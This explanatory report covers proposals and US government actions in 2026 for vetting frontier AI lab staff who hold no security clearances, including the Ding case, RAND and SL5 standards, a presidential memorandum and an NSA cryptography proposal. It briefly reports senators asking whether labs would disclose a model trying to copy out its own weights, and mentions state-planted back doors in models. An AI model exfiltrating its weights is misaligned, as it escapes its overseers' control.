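# Government vetting of AI lab staff who hold no classified contracts

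## What is a security clearance, and why do most AI lab staff not have one?

A security clearance is a decision by the US government that a person is eligible for access to classified information. The system developed around defence and intelligence work, and it covers a private company's employees only if the company handles government secrets. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have valuable secrets of their own, chiefly model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The weights are usually the lab's private property and unclassified, so the people who can access them do not need a clearance and have no routine way to get one. Several analysts have proposed that federal agencies help vet those people anyway, and a presidential memorandum addressed the subject in 2026. Vetting here means any check,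 by a company or a government, of a person's trustworthiness before or during access to something sensitive.

### What makes information classified

The legal meaning of "classified" is much narrower than the everyday sense of "secret." *Acronyms and Definitions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), defines information as classified only if someone has determined, under an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, that national security requires its protection, and has marked it accordingly.

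Executive Order 13526, which the White House issued in 2009, is the order now in use. It allows information to be classified only if four conditions are met. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must be owned or controlled by the US government, or produced by or for it. It must fall within one of the order's listed categories. The official must also judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The level of classification (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) depends on how serious the damage would be.

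The ownership condition is the obstacle for AI labs. The government neither owns nor controls a model that a lab trains with its own money and staff, however much harm a thief could do with it. The model's weights also fall outside the milder category of "controlled unclassified information", which covers sensitive material that agencies handle without classifying it. The category excludes anything a private organisation keeps in its own systems, unless it came from an agency or from work for one.

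### One engineer's clearance, in order

Suppose a US citizen writes radar software for a defence contractor, and the contractor wins a contract with classified specifications. Section 117.10 of the federal industrial security rules, in the eCFR, sets out what must happen before she may read them.

An engineer cannot request a security clearance for herself. Her employer must first determine that access to classified information is essential to her tasks on a classified contract, and then ask the government to clear her. The employer is then her sponsor, the term for an agency or cleared contractor that requests a clearance for a person or company and states why access is necessary. Under government rules, contractors must keep these requests to a minimum and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". A company can request a clearance for someone it has not yet hired, but only after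 the candidate has accepted a written offer, and the job must begin within 45 days of the clearance.

The engineer's employer starts the process. She proves her citizenship, gives her fingerprints and fills in Standard Form 86, a long federal questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and police record. A security officer at her company reads the form before it goes to the government. The officer may use her answers only to check that they are complete, and may not share them inside the company.

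The next step is the background investigation, which gathers the records and interviews used to make the decision. Confidential and Secret access require a lighter tier of investigation than Top Secret. Investigators use automated record checks where they can, hold interviews when the case requires it, and at some agencies add a polygraph. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, handles investigations for most defence contractors. In June 2026, the agency told a reporter that AI was taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026). One of its officials described software that makes "little tiny decisions" and then passes the case up to a human.

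A government adjudicator then decides whether the person is eligible, judging the investigation's findings against the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4. These cover concerns such as foreign influence, financial trouble and drug involvement. If nothing adverse has turned up so far, the government can grant temporary eligibility while the investigation continues, normally for no more than a year.

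After a favourable decision, the engineer must still sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government in front of a witness before she can see classified information. If she refuses, her employer must deny her access and report the refusal. She also needs a "need-to-know" for the particular information, so a Top Secret clearance does not give anyone the right to browse Top Secret documents.

After that, automated checks of her records continue for as long as she stays eligible, a process called continuous vetting. A new arrest or a large unpaid debt can prompt a fresh look. She also has to report some things herself. When the Department of Defense (2020) turned the program's operating manual into a federal regulation, it incorporated a directive that requires all cleared contractor staff to report certain events in their own lives. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison,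 2026) reports that contractors have complained about the handling of continuous vetting alerts, and that the agency is gathering more information on how alerts are managed and closed.

If the engineer had been a foreign national, the process would probably never have started. The rules require contractors to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of duties that may require classified access. The exception is a "limited access authorization", for the rare non-citizen whose unusual skills a specific contract urgently needs when no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. It never covers Top Secret or intelligence information. AI labs recruit from all over the world, so this restriction would affect them much more than it would a radar contractor.

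### Why a company cannot apply for itself

The engineer's employer had to qualify before she could, under the National Industrial Security Program, through which the government shares classified information with private organisations and requires them to protect it. Five bodies run the program, each for its own field: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. Under the program's governing directive in the eCFR, a company falls under their authority when it enters or competes for a contract or agreement that involves access to classified information, whether for a purchase, a licence or a grant.

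A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information or take on classified work. Storing classified documents on the premises requires a further approval. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* lists the conditions for a clearance. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States, have a record of lawful conduct and be free of serious foreign control. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider threat programme must each hold a personal clearance. The company must also need the access for a legitimate US or foreign government purpose.

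A company cannot apply for its own clearance. Only a government contracting office or a company that already has a clearance may sponsor it, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's briefing for would-be contractors. The sponsored company may not use its clearance in advertising, and the government can end the clearance once the company no longer needs access.

The clearance program turns away firms that volunteer for stricter security because its purpose is to protect the government's own secrets after they leave government hands. Each new clearance increases the number of people who might lose those secrets, so by that standard a clearance without classified work adds risk and protects nothing. A lab that requested clearances for all its training engineers, on the grounds that its weights are worth stealing, would be asking the program to protect the lab's secrets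 instead of the government's. The request would also conflict with the ban on caches of cleared employees and the wider rule that a clearance requires a foreseeable need for access.

### Where the frontier labs stand

Frontier labs sell to defence and intelligence customers, and some of their employees hold clearances for that work, though the number does not appear to be public. This business can be large, but it can also shrink quickly. In June 2026 the Pentagon (now also called the Department of War) announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after a dispute over their military use (Fortune, 2026). Because clearances depend on contracts, such a dispute can remove a lab's reason for holding them without making its model weights any less attractive to spies.

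Most of the work a thief would want to steal falls outside classified contracts. Training methods, unreleased models and model weights are commercial secrets, and the lab sets the rules for access to them. A cleared researcher needs the government's permission to work on a classified project, but not to work on the lab's next commercial model. The government's record checks on that researcher continue during both kinds of work, but they cover only the few people cleared for the contracts, who may not be the people able to copy the weights.

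### Why insiders matter

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* outlines the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded to a personal cloud account more than two thousand pages of confidential files describing the custom chips, networking hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models. Around June 2022 he was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding another and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's technology to build his own AI supercomputer. He moved the files onto his personal computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

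A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but he upheld the trade secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge said the evidence suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding's sentence was one day short of a year in prison, with two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing. The State Department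 has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

People cite the Ding case in support of government vetting, and it does show that one employee with ordinary access can steal a great deal. It is weaker evidence of a foreign state planting or running an agent. A check when Ding was hired in 2019 could not have found his connection to the Chinese company, because the company courted him about three years later, around the time he began stealing. Later checks might have found it, but only if the government had access to some record of his dealings in China, which is far from certain. Reuters describes Ding as a Chinese national, so a clearance requirement would almost certainly have excluded him on citizenship alone, and it would have excluded many honest colleagues too.

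Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, argues that employers need outside help because they lack information about their recruits. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) said that no law requires new hires to disclose foreign state backing or membership of a government talent programme, so a technology company cannot know whether a recruit draws a second salary from a programme with ties to the Chinese military. Lyons co-founded a group that helps companies defend against economic espionage and so has a professional interest in raising the alarm, but the information gap seems real. Government vetting would fill it only where an agency already has the missing information or can find it.

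The labs have been building their own defences. In the filing for its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation of the companies' defences. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own employees, and it told the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. (Insider risk is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages.) OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years in charge of corporate security,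 and walled off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Much of this information comes from the companies or from people who know their plans, and it doesn't show how well the measures work against a patient intelligence service.

### Clearance, background check, company screening

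"Clearing" AI researchers can mean different things. Strictly speaking, a security clearance is only a government decision about access to classified information. Getting one requires a sponsor and a reason tied to government work, and a lab does not have to give a clearance holder access to its model weights.

The government can also check a person's background without giving them a security clearance or access to classified information. An agency compares the person's name and fingerprints with its records and decides whether they may have access to a place or a material, as already happens for many workers at American ports and nuclear power plants.

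A lab runs its own staff screening and decides what to check, within employment and privacy law. It can check references, search commercial records, hold interviews and later monitor employees' behaviour on its own systems. It has no access to intelligence files, but it can refuse to hire someone or cut off their access the same day. A British researcher with a clean record could pass both a lab's screening and a government background check and still be ineligible for an ordinary US clearance.

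## Who has proposed government vetting of AI lab staff, and what do they ask for?

Since 2024, security researchers, a political scientist, a former CIA officer and two writers on export controls have argued for stronger vetting at frontier labs, usually with government help. They differ over whether the government or the lab should make the decision, how many people to check, and whether to single out foreign staff. Most do not say what should happen to an employee who fails.

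### RAND's security levels

Many of these writers measure a lab's defences on the five-level scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and defined each level by the kind of attacker it could probably stop. Level 3 is the first that should stop insiders and cybercrime gangs. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hacking groups, and Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged Level 5 impossible to reach in 2024 and thought a lab would probably need help from the national security agencies to get there.

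RAND's report has fairly little on staff. At Level 3 a lab trains its employees and runs an insider threat programme. At Level 4 it also occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets investors and others in positions of influence. Level 5 requires protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence material. The government would clear anyone handling such material, but RAND lists this standard under the security of the weights, not under personnel. RAND wrote the report for companies and left government action out of its scope.

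A year later, Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, proposed a government role in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo asked the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence, to develop screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, working with the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Nevo wanted a process that did not slow hiring too much, and accepted that it might need exceptions to employment law.

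Nevo treated security clearances as a separate matter, and asked for key people in the industry to get them faster so that intelligence agencies can share classified warnings with them. This is a conventional use of a clearance. For example, a lab's head of security may need one to hear what the government knows about a spy.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that giving more staff clearances would let labs bid for classified work and receive threat intelligence, and that deeper investigations would protect the model weights. They suggest that the government could either extend the clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles or use parts of it, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing clearances.

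For the paper, more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked possible security measures. They placed government background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance, so even a sympathetic group did not see them as the most urgent measure. Nevo is a senior author of this paper too, so its support for vetting is not independent of the earlier essay.

Its two examples are also weaker than they look. Gekker and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that Linwei Ding had stolen Google's secrets for China's benefit, but the judge threw out the espionage counts a month later. The other example is the North Korean operatives who have used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs to get remote IT jobs in the United States. Those cases are a good reason to check that new hires are who they claim to be, but much weaker evidence that anyone needs to examine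 the debts and friendships of a researcher whose identity is not in doubt.

### A standard that labs could run themselves

The most detailed scheme comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from the labs, data centre companies and government specialists. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They want labs to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. They plan for an attack by a state operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse every part.

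Under the standard, a lab gives each position a "Sensitivity Level" from 1, for ordinary corporate access, to 5, for the custodians of the weights. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance form. The lab uses only sources legally open to private organisations. At levels 4 and 5 it also interviews the employee and the employee's references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1, shortening to every 13 months at level 5.

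Employees at level 3 and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From level 4 they must also give notice of travel, and level 5 adds restrictions that last after they leave the company. Only level 5 staff may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one level 5 custodian must take part. A dishonest custodian whom the vetting missed would therefore need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

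The standard calls a level 5 approval a "clearance", but the lab grants it and it gives no access to classified information. Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of the government's programmes, but doubt it is strong enough. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, an arrangement for sharing information, or a new law.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later working version of the rule, sets out two paths in response to this doubt. Either the government investigates and decides under its existing powers, possibly with new legislation, or labs run the five levels themselves, ideally with information from the government. The task force considers the government path stronger. Its judgement carries some weight because it has worked through the private alternative in detail, but that judgement applies to an extreme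 opponent. A lab that is mainly worried about an engineer copying files for a start-up could reduce that risk considerably with two-person approval and good monitoring.

### Proposals from other quarters

The toughest proposal is *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), by a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy. It would leave low-risk models unregulated and require transparency and safety tests for a middle tier. For high-risk models, Arnold wants government-audited data centres, "federal vetting and clearance" for personnel, and a new classification system that would make the models and the methods behind them state secrets. The tiers would depend on features such as a model's capacity for strategic planning and for making decisions on its own. Arnold would have a White House task force set the exact thresholds,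 and he thinks a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary.

Arnold takes much of his evidence from an April 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI, which had unusual access to the labs. Gladstone had already looked at AI safety in coordination with the State Department, and the Washington Times (2024) reported that the firm found minimal security and people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. The 2025 findings that Arnold cites include attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000, Chinese components that might contain back doors, and a way to work out a small model's design from its hardware's power consumption. Vetting employees would fix none of these problems. The finding relevant to staff is that China probably already obtains important secrets through human and signals intelligence.

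The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has also asked the White House to act. Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks* describes a memo that recommends stronger protection of model weights and more information sharing between agencies and companies, though neither recommendation specifies who should vet the people with access.

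In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published by Just Security in July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel call for every frontier lab whose foreign staff might reach controlled information to have a technology control plan that includes vetting. These plans are written procedures for who may use controlled technology and on what conditions. Defence and semiconductor companies use them to manage a US export rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as exporting it to that person's country of nationality. A foreign person is, broadly, someone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee.

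They propose three grades of vetting. Most foreign staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would be asked about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and a review under guidelines adapted from those for security clearances.

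Lyons proposed a broader plan to the Senate in April 2026. It would require counterintelligence assessments and foreign-influence checks for "every federal contractor and grant recipient", without specifying whether the checks would cover each employee. It would also give technology companies federal authority to check their own employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, a test that the government normally applies to firms. Lyons separately proposed letting the government designate organisations used as channels for economic espionage, including foreign talent programmes, and making it a crime to knowingly take their money. Employers would then have clear grounds to dismiss an employee they found being paid by such an organisation.

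### The proposals side by side

The table leaves out RAND's 2024 report, which proposed no government action. "Not stated" means the proposal gives no answer.

| Proposal | Whom would it cover? | Who would investigate? | Who would decide? | Would labs have a choice? | What would follow from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo | Staff with access to sensitive systems | Not stated; two federal agencies would design the process | Not stated | Left open | Not stated |
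| Gekker and colleagues | Staff and contractors who handle weights, training data, code or key methods | Government, with ongoing checks by the lab | Government for a clearance; otherwise not stated | Left open; the law should make clear which firms must comply | No access above the person's level; effect on the job not stated |
| Thiergart and colleagues | All staff, in five levels | The lab, perhaps with government help | The lab | Yes | Access may stop if monitoring raises concerns; a separate document covers adjudication |
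| Arnold | Staff on high-risk models | Federal government; agency not stated | Federal government | No | Not stated |
| Just Security | Foreign-person staff, in three grades | The lab, with government help | The lab, on a government recommendation; government for export licences | Yes for vetting, no for export law | Narrower access, or an application for a licence |
| Lyons | Federal contractors and grant recipients; employees of technology companies | The company for its own employees; otherwise not stated | The company for its own employees; otherwise not stated | No for contractors and grant recipients; yes for other companies | Not stated for the checks; dismissal under a separate proposal |

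The last column has the most gaps, though it is probably the most important one for employees. One lab might move a researcher who loses access to the weights to another project, while another might dismiss them. The column on choice covers only the lab's choice. If a lab volunteers, its employees may still have to accept the checks or give up the work.

### Clearance or advice

The government clears people only for access to classified information. Arnold's plan would meet that condition by classifying the models. But anyone without a clearance would then lose access to them, including nearly all the foreign researchers who now work on them. Arnold does not discuss those researchers.

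Khawam and Schnabel would let the lab decide who gets access. The government would send the lab a recommendation but keep any sensitive intelligence to itself. Lyons also wants companies to make their own decisions, but with more legal freedom to investigate. Both texts treat California's rules on background reports as an obstacle.

Nevo makes the main argument against leaving vetting to the labs, which is that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its models. For instance, a back door planted by a foreign state for use in a war would not reduce the company's peacetime profits. A lab that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that do not. By this reasoning, a lab might well overlook a worrying report about a star researcher. If the government decided who gets access, the lab would not face that temptation, and a researcher who was refused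 could not get the same access at a competitor.

But a government decision has drawbacks that a recommendation does not. An agency that knows little about a particular job can only approve or refuse someone, whereas a lab can keep them on and remove the one permission that causes concern. The government would also gain a veto over who works on a private company's products. In practice, the two approaches may differ less than they seem to. A lab that received an unfavourable recommendation without the reasons would find it hard to ignore, because it would have to explain itself if the person later stole something.

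### How many people to vet

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the model weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggested building restricted software interfaces that let people use a model without being able to copy it. A lab that builds good interfaces can therefore do deep vetting on fewer of its staff.

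That works for weights, which are enormous files kept in a few places, but less well for research ideas, which an engineer can memorize or let slip in conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply RAND's levels to the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. These can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. At the two highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list "government-standard personnel vetting" among the likely measures and note that some measures may need the government's help.

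To protect its best ideas this way, a lab would have to vet many of its researchers and executives rather than a few dozen custodians. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what this protection would take but do not recommend it, leaving each organisation to judge whether an idea is worth it. They also suggest dividing information so that fewer people know a whole technique, which would reduce the vetting but make it harder for researchers to work together.

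The SL5 standard is the broadest of the proposals, since even staff with basic corporate access would fill in the Private SF-86. This seems hard to justify on security grounds alone. A recruiter or an accountant who cannot reach the weights would give the lab a detailed account of their life, and the lab would then hold a file on each employee that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. Scaling the questionnaire to the job, as Khawam and Schnabel do, would avoid much of this problem.

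### Foreign staff or everyone

Nobody in this group proposes barring people by nationality alone. Khawam and Schnabel wrote partly in response to reports that officials had considered keeping foreign employees away from frontier models. They cite an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes many people who are now citizens, so it does not measure how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, but the loss would clearly be large. Khawam and Schnabel expect that a ban would push researchers towards foreign competitors, including China.

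Even so, their scheme covers only foreign persons, because export law does, so it would not screen Americans who might be spying. An American engineer with gambling debts can copy files as easily as anyone else, and Gekker and colleagues list financial pressure and ideology alongside foreign recruitment as ways insiders become threats. Lyons gives the example of Charles Lieber, an American chemist who, by Lyons's account, drew $50,000 a month from a university with ties to the Chinese military.

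Checking everyone in the same way does not make the burden equal, though. Lyons told the senators to target the Chinese party-state and not Chinese people, who are often its first victims. Lyons also warned that Chinese citizens can go to prison if they refuse their government's requests, and that officials put pressure on families. If that is the danger, a researcher's relatives in China are a reason for concern however honest the researcher is. Khawam and Schnabel want contacts and conduct to count instead of nationality, but their reviewers would look for, among other things, continuing contact with people in certain countries, which could include weekly calls to a parent in Shanghai. A fair reviewer can allow for that, but people from a few countries will still face most of the extra questions.

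None of the proposals solves the problem of vetting foreign staff. Much of their history lies abroad, where American investigators may struggle to check it. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-US citizens and overseas offices among their open questions.

### Why not hire a private firm?

A rich lab could hire former government investigators to do much of this work. They could meet applicants in person, confirm their identities and degrees, interview old colleagues, search court records and, with consent, look at the applicants' finances. The SL5 standard is close to a plan for this.

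Gekker and colleagues reply that the commercial checks most technology companies use typically cover only criminal records and past employment. Such checks miss debts that could invite blackmail, contacts with foreign intelligence services and other vulnerabilities to coercion. This is true of an inexpensive check, but Gekker and colleagues are comparing the government's most thorough vetting with the private sector's most basic. A lab that followed the SL5 standard would also ask about foreign contacts and interview references for its most sensitive jobs. Gekker and colleagues themselves expect many companies to need specialist personnel security firms.

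Government vetting still has two advantages over private vetting. An applicant who lies on government forms can face legal penalties, while one who lies to a lab usually risks little more than the job. Only an agency can check names against intelligence files, though this helps only with people already in them. Gekker and colleagues do not estimate how many dangerous hires a government investigation would catch that a thorough private one would miss. Without such an estimate, the case for having agencies check names against their files is much stronger than the case for having them repeat the interviews and record searches that a lab can already pay for.

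## What has the US government ordered or considered?

By early December 2026 the US government had not publicly required vetting for lab staff who do only unclassified work. It had offered to help with vetting, and one lab's foreign staff had lost access to two models for more than two weeks because of an export rule. Only anonymous sources have described the toughest measure under discussion, compulsory clearances for some researchers.

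### Questions from Congress

A recent Intelligence Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy for the intelligence agencies, included a plan for an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft and espionage. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, the topics include model weights, insider threats and clearance adjudications. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, would consult private AI developers and other parts of government.

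ClearanceJobs illustrates the plan with a hypothetical government programme to build advanced AI in a highly secure environment, where the ordinary clearance system could cover the staff. The article does not describe any duty on private labs to vet anyone, or report whether the provision became law. The playbook is therefore better evidence of what legislators wanted than of any rule in force.

On 29 April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies with questions about their staff: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The Office of Senator Jim Banks announced the letter in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, which heard Tom Lyons's testimony on economic espionage the same month. The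 senators requested written answers by 26 May, but the letter was not a subpoena.

They asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, how many people can reach the model weights directly or indirectly, and how that number has changed. They also asked how many Chinese nationals the company employs, how many of them can reach the weights, and which jobs, if any, are closed to them. Full answers would give outsiders facts they can now only guess at, including how many people a vetting scheme would need to cover.

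The senators asked for a headcount of Chinese nationals but of no other nationality. They cited a 2025 report that Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, and that people with family or money in mainland China are especially exposed to pressure. This is a reason to ask about ties to China, but a count of Chinese nationals measures those ties badly because it leaves out, for example, American citizens whose parents live there. The senators also cited the case of Linwei Ding, whose espionage convictions still stood at the time, and wrote that the Justice Department had found that Chinese national policy motivated him.

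Besides spying by employees, the senators asked in their letter whether a company would tell the government if one of its models tried to copy out its own weights, a danger that background checks on employees cannot reduce. They also asked what help from Congress or the government would be useful, which gave the labs a chance to request vetting.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order on AI innovation and security created a voluntary framework for developers to share powerful models with the government before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation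 that places technical experts in federal jobs.

Defense One (2026) reported that the order explicitly prohibits a mandatory licensing or approval process for new AI models. That prohibition does not obviously extend to compulsory checks on the people who build them.

Just Security cites an account in The Information, a technology news site, that administration officials had floated a harsher measure, barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. Objections from industry kept the idea out of the order. It is hard to tell from this account how close the idea came to adoption, but it evidently got far enough to alarm the companies.

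### Section 4(c) of the June memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. Section 4(c) contains the offer of help with vetting.

Trump ordered four officials to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, by 3 October, to help secure the most advanced American AI. The four are the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, working through the NSA's AI Security Center. They must consult the president's assistant for science and technology. The partnerships are meant to address dangers including malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

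The memorandum lists six kinds of help that such partnerships "may include". The third is "assisting with personnel vetting". The others are threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, security research that companies cannot do alone, better protection for data centres, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. The four officials therefore had to form partnerships, but they did not have to include vetting in any of them and could comply just by briefing a few labs on Chinese hacking groups.

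A lab can also decline these partnerships. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), presents them as an offer to willing companies, and the law firm Crowell & Moring also reads them as voluntary in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. A lab with large government contracts may feel less free to refuse, because Trump also told agencies in the memorandum to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies do not mention staff vetting, so declining a partnership is not a stated ground for losing a contract, but a company already in dispute with the Pentagon might not want to risk it.

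"Assisting" suggests that the lab would keep running its own vetting with some government help. The memorandum does not define that help, which could be checking names against watch lists, a full background investigation, or training for the lab's security team. Trump also left open who would pay, whether the lab would learn what the government found, and what would happen to an employee with a bad result. The outside proposals have much the same gaps.

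The memorandum's published text never mentions security clearances. Officials must carry it out within existing law and available funding, so the usual conditions for a clearance still apply. Nobody can enforce the memorandum in court, so a lab could not sue to get help, and an employee could not use it to challenge how an agency gave that help.

Trump addressed the memorandum to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the heads of the FBI and the federal personnel office, among others, but section 4(c) gives none of those three a duty. Nevo had wanted CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, to develop the screening. The Pentagon's background investigators do report to one of the four officials who have duties under that section, though the memorandum does not name their agency. A separate provision for a reserve of outside AI experts is meant to recruit help for the government, not to protect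 the labs.

### Anthropic's foreign staff lose access

On 12 June, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any destination or to any foreign person. According to Just Security, the requirement applied wherever the foreign person was, so it covered foreign staff at Anthropic's offices in the United States.

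Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also stopped its own foreign employees from using them. On 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation, the department lifted the controls and Anthropic began to restore access. The settlement covered only those two models, and the department could send a similar letter about another model or to another lab.

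Unlike the senators' letter or section 4(c), this order affected staff immediately, but it involved no vetting. The licence requirement depended on a person's legal status. A Canadian engineer with ten years of blameless service would have needed a licence as a foreign person, while an American hired the week before would not. Commerce could in principle have granted the engineer a licence, but a favourable background check would not have removed the need for one.

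The letter also came from the Commerce Department, which, as Horizon notes, has no task under the memorandum. A lab that accepted the NSA's help in vetting its foreign researchers would have had no assurance that Commerce would let them keep working. The Information reported that the letter revived fears across the industry of a crackdown on foreign talent.

### After the October deadline

No agency appears to have announced a partnership under section 4(c) by 3 October or in the following two months. Officials may still have met the deadline, because Trump did not require them to disclose the partnerships. He also did not require them to submit their work on the partnerships for review before publication, as he did for some other tasks in the memorandum, such as a joint strategy on AI risk. In the memorandum, Trump also promised a classified annex by early September, which could contain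 vetting instructions that the public will not see.

The secrecy has some justification, since a foreign intelligence service could use a published list of vetted roles to choose which employees to approach. But it also means that lab employees can find out whether an agency has begun helping their employer check them only if the employer tells them.

### A clearance rule for cryptography research

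The government's next reported move concerned research on breaking encryption. Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems meant to be too hard for attackers to solve. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their progress on the relevant mathematics was much faster than expected, in private conversations dating back to the summer. The labs believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but they had not done so.

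The administration asked them to pause. VandeHei writes that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. The episode is therefore partly about insider risk, although the secret was a line of research rather than a model's weights.

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much more formal controls, in a story that Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Under the proposals, which two anonymous sources described, people in the AI industry would need US government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see any significant findings first, and commercial users would face limits on using AI to find flaws in encryption. The agency had already shared the proposed rules with AI companies. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant them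 as formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

A clearance requirement would go much further than section 4(c). The memorandum offers a willing company help with its own vetting, whereas the requirement would let the government decide who may do the research. It would also reach different people. It would cover mathematicians who study encryption, even if they have no access to model weights, but could miss the engineers who look after the weights, since they may never work on encryption. The rule would therefore probably do little to prevent the theft of models.

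The government would also have to find a legal way to classify the labs' research, or use security clearances for a new purpose. Reuters noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. One of its sources said that the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and forbid them to see it. US labs employ foreign experts in many countries, and would have to seek exemptions for them or limit the research to Americans.

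### How much did the labs pause?

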